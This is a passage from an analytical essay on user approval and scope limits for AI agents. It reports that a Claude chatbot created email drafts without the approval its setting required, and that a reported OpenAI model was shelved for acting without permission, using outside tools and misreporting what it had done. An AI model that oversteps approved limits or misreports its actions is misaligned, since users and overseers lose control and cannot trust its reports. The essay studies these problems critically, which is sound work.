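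Michael and Roesner found a different gap in the Claude chatbot. With a setting marked "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the reasoning isn't absurd, since asking for a draft normally implies permission to create one. However, the label implies that users will make the final decision. If the provider wants to treat some requests as sufficient approval, it should say so in the label. Commercial agents change quickly, and the researchers couldn't inspect the code, so both findings may already be out of date.

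### Approving the parts

Even a user who reads every prompt sees only one action at a time. In Yan's scripted day, the airport ride cost $35, the travel insurance $12 and the lounge pass $25. Someone who approved all three spent $72, perhaps without deciding that transport and extras were worth that much in total. But she would find it hard to complain, because each prompt gave the price and she could have added up the prices herself.

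Other combinations are harder to see. Suppose that on Monday Nadia's agent asks to post her address in a neighbourhood group, so that people nearby can offer to water her plants. On Thursday it asks to post that she is leaving for Hawaii. Each request is reasonable, but together the posts let strangers work out which flat is empty. Nadia permitted both posts, but it doesn't follow that she permitted the provider to reveal that her home was empty, if that never crossed her mind and the second prompt didn't mention the first.

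The intention and communicative views support her, because she had no such disclosure in mind. The evidential view probably does too, since the stakes were high and the agent had both posts on record and could easily have pointed out the connection. The conventional view supports her less, because by ordinary standards her clear answers to the two questions permit both posts.

None of the three studies tested whether people notice what their approvals add up to, so we don't know how often they do. Noticing will probably get harder. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) note that one instruction can set off a long chain of actions that depend on one another. They argue that overseeing an agent requires more than being "in the loop". A person also needs the power to intervene, enough information to understand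 the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure for objecting and putting things right. An "allow" button gives her some power to intervene but may give her very little information.

### Fixing a scope and keeping to it

Everything so far concerns how a user sets limits on what an agent may do. But the inbox incident suggests that an agent can break those limits even when the user has done her part.

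OpenAI faced the same problem on a larger scale. According to the Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of concerns its researchers raised during internal testing. Reuters relied on a Wall Street Journal story, which also appears as Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and that it did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would proceed without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

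These reports give no scores and don't describe the tests, so they can't show how often the model overstepped or how it would have treated ordinary users. They do show that a developer regarded staying within scope as a property of the model, one that can get worse in a new version even as the model gets better at finishing tasks. A user's understanding has no effect on that property, and she has not consented to more just because the model oversteps.

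The model's dishonesty would also have weakened the user's control afterwards. Salerno and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the practitioners they surveyed check an agent's changes by hand. Manual checks work for a file they can open, but less well for a message the agent sent and didn't report.

One remedy is to enforce the limit outside the model. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to let an agent buy a flight. The user can give the agent her card number and tell it to stick to a budget, which is safe only if the model is reliable. Or she can authorise it to buy from a booking service that stores the card securely and enforces a spending limit.

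A hard limit works best for things that software can measure, such as an amount of money or the contents of a folder, and less well for kinds of action. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools into categories so that a user's rules can apply to them, and simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program failed to block 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4 per cent of the others. Nadia's agent also could not have learned from a spending limit that she might want a refundable ticket.

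The alternative is to have the agent ask more often, but that also has drawbacks. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning that it gives up on a task when it meets an obstacle. Users face a similar trade-off, because an agent that asks about everything trains them to stop reading the prompts, and they may then approve actions they don't understand. With fewer prompts, each one could give the reason for the action, its price, and whether the user can reverse it.
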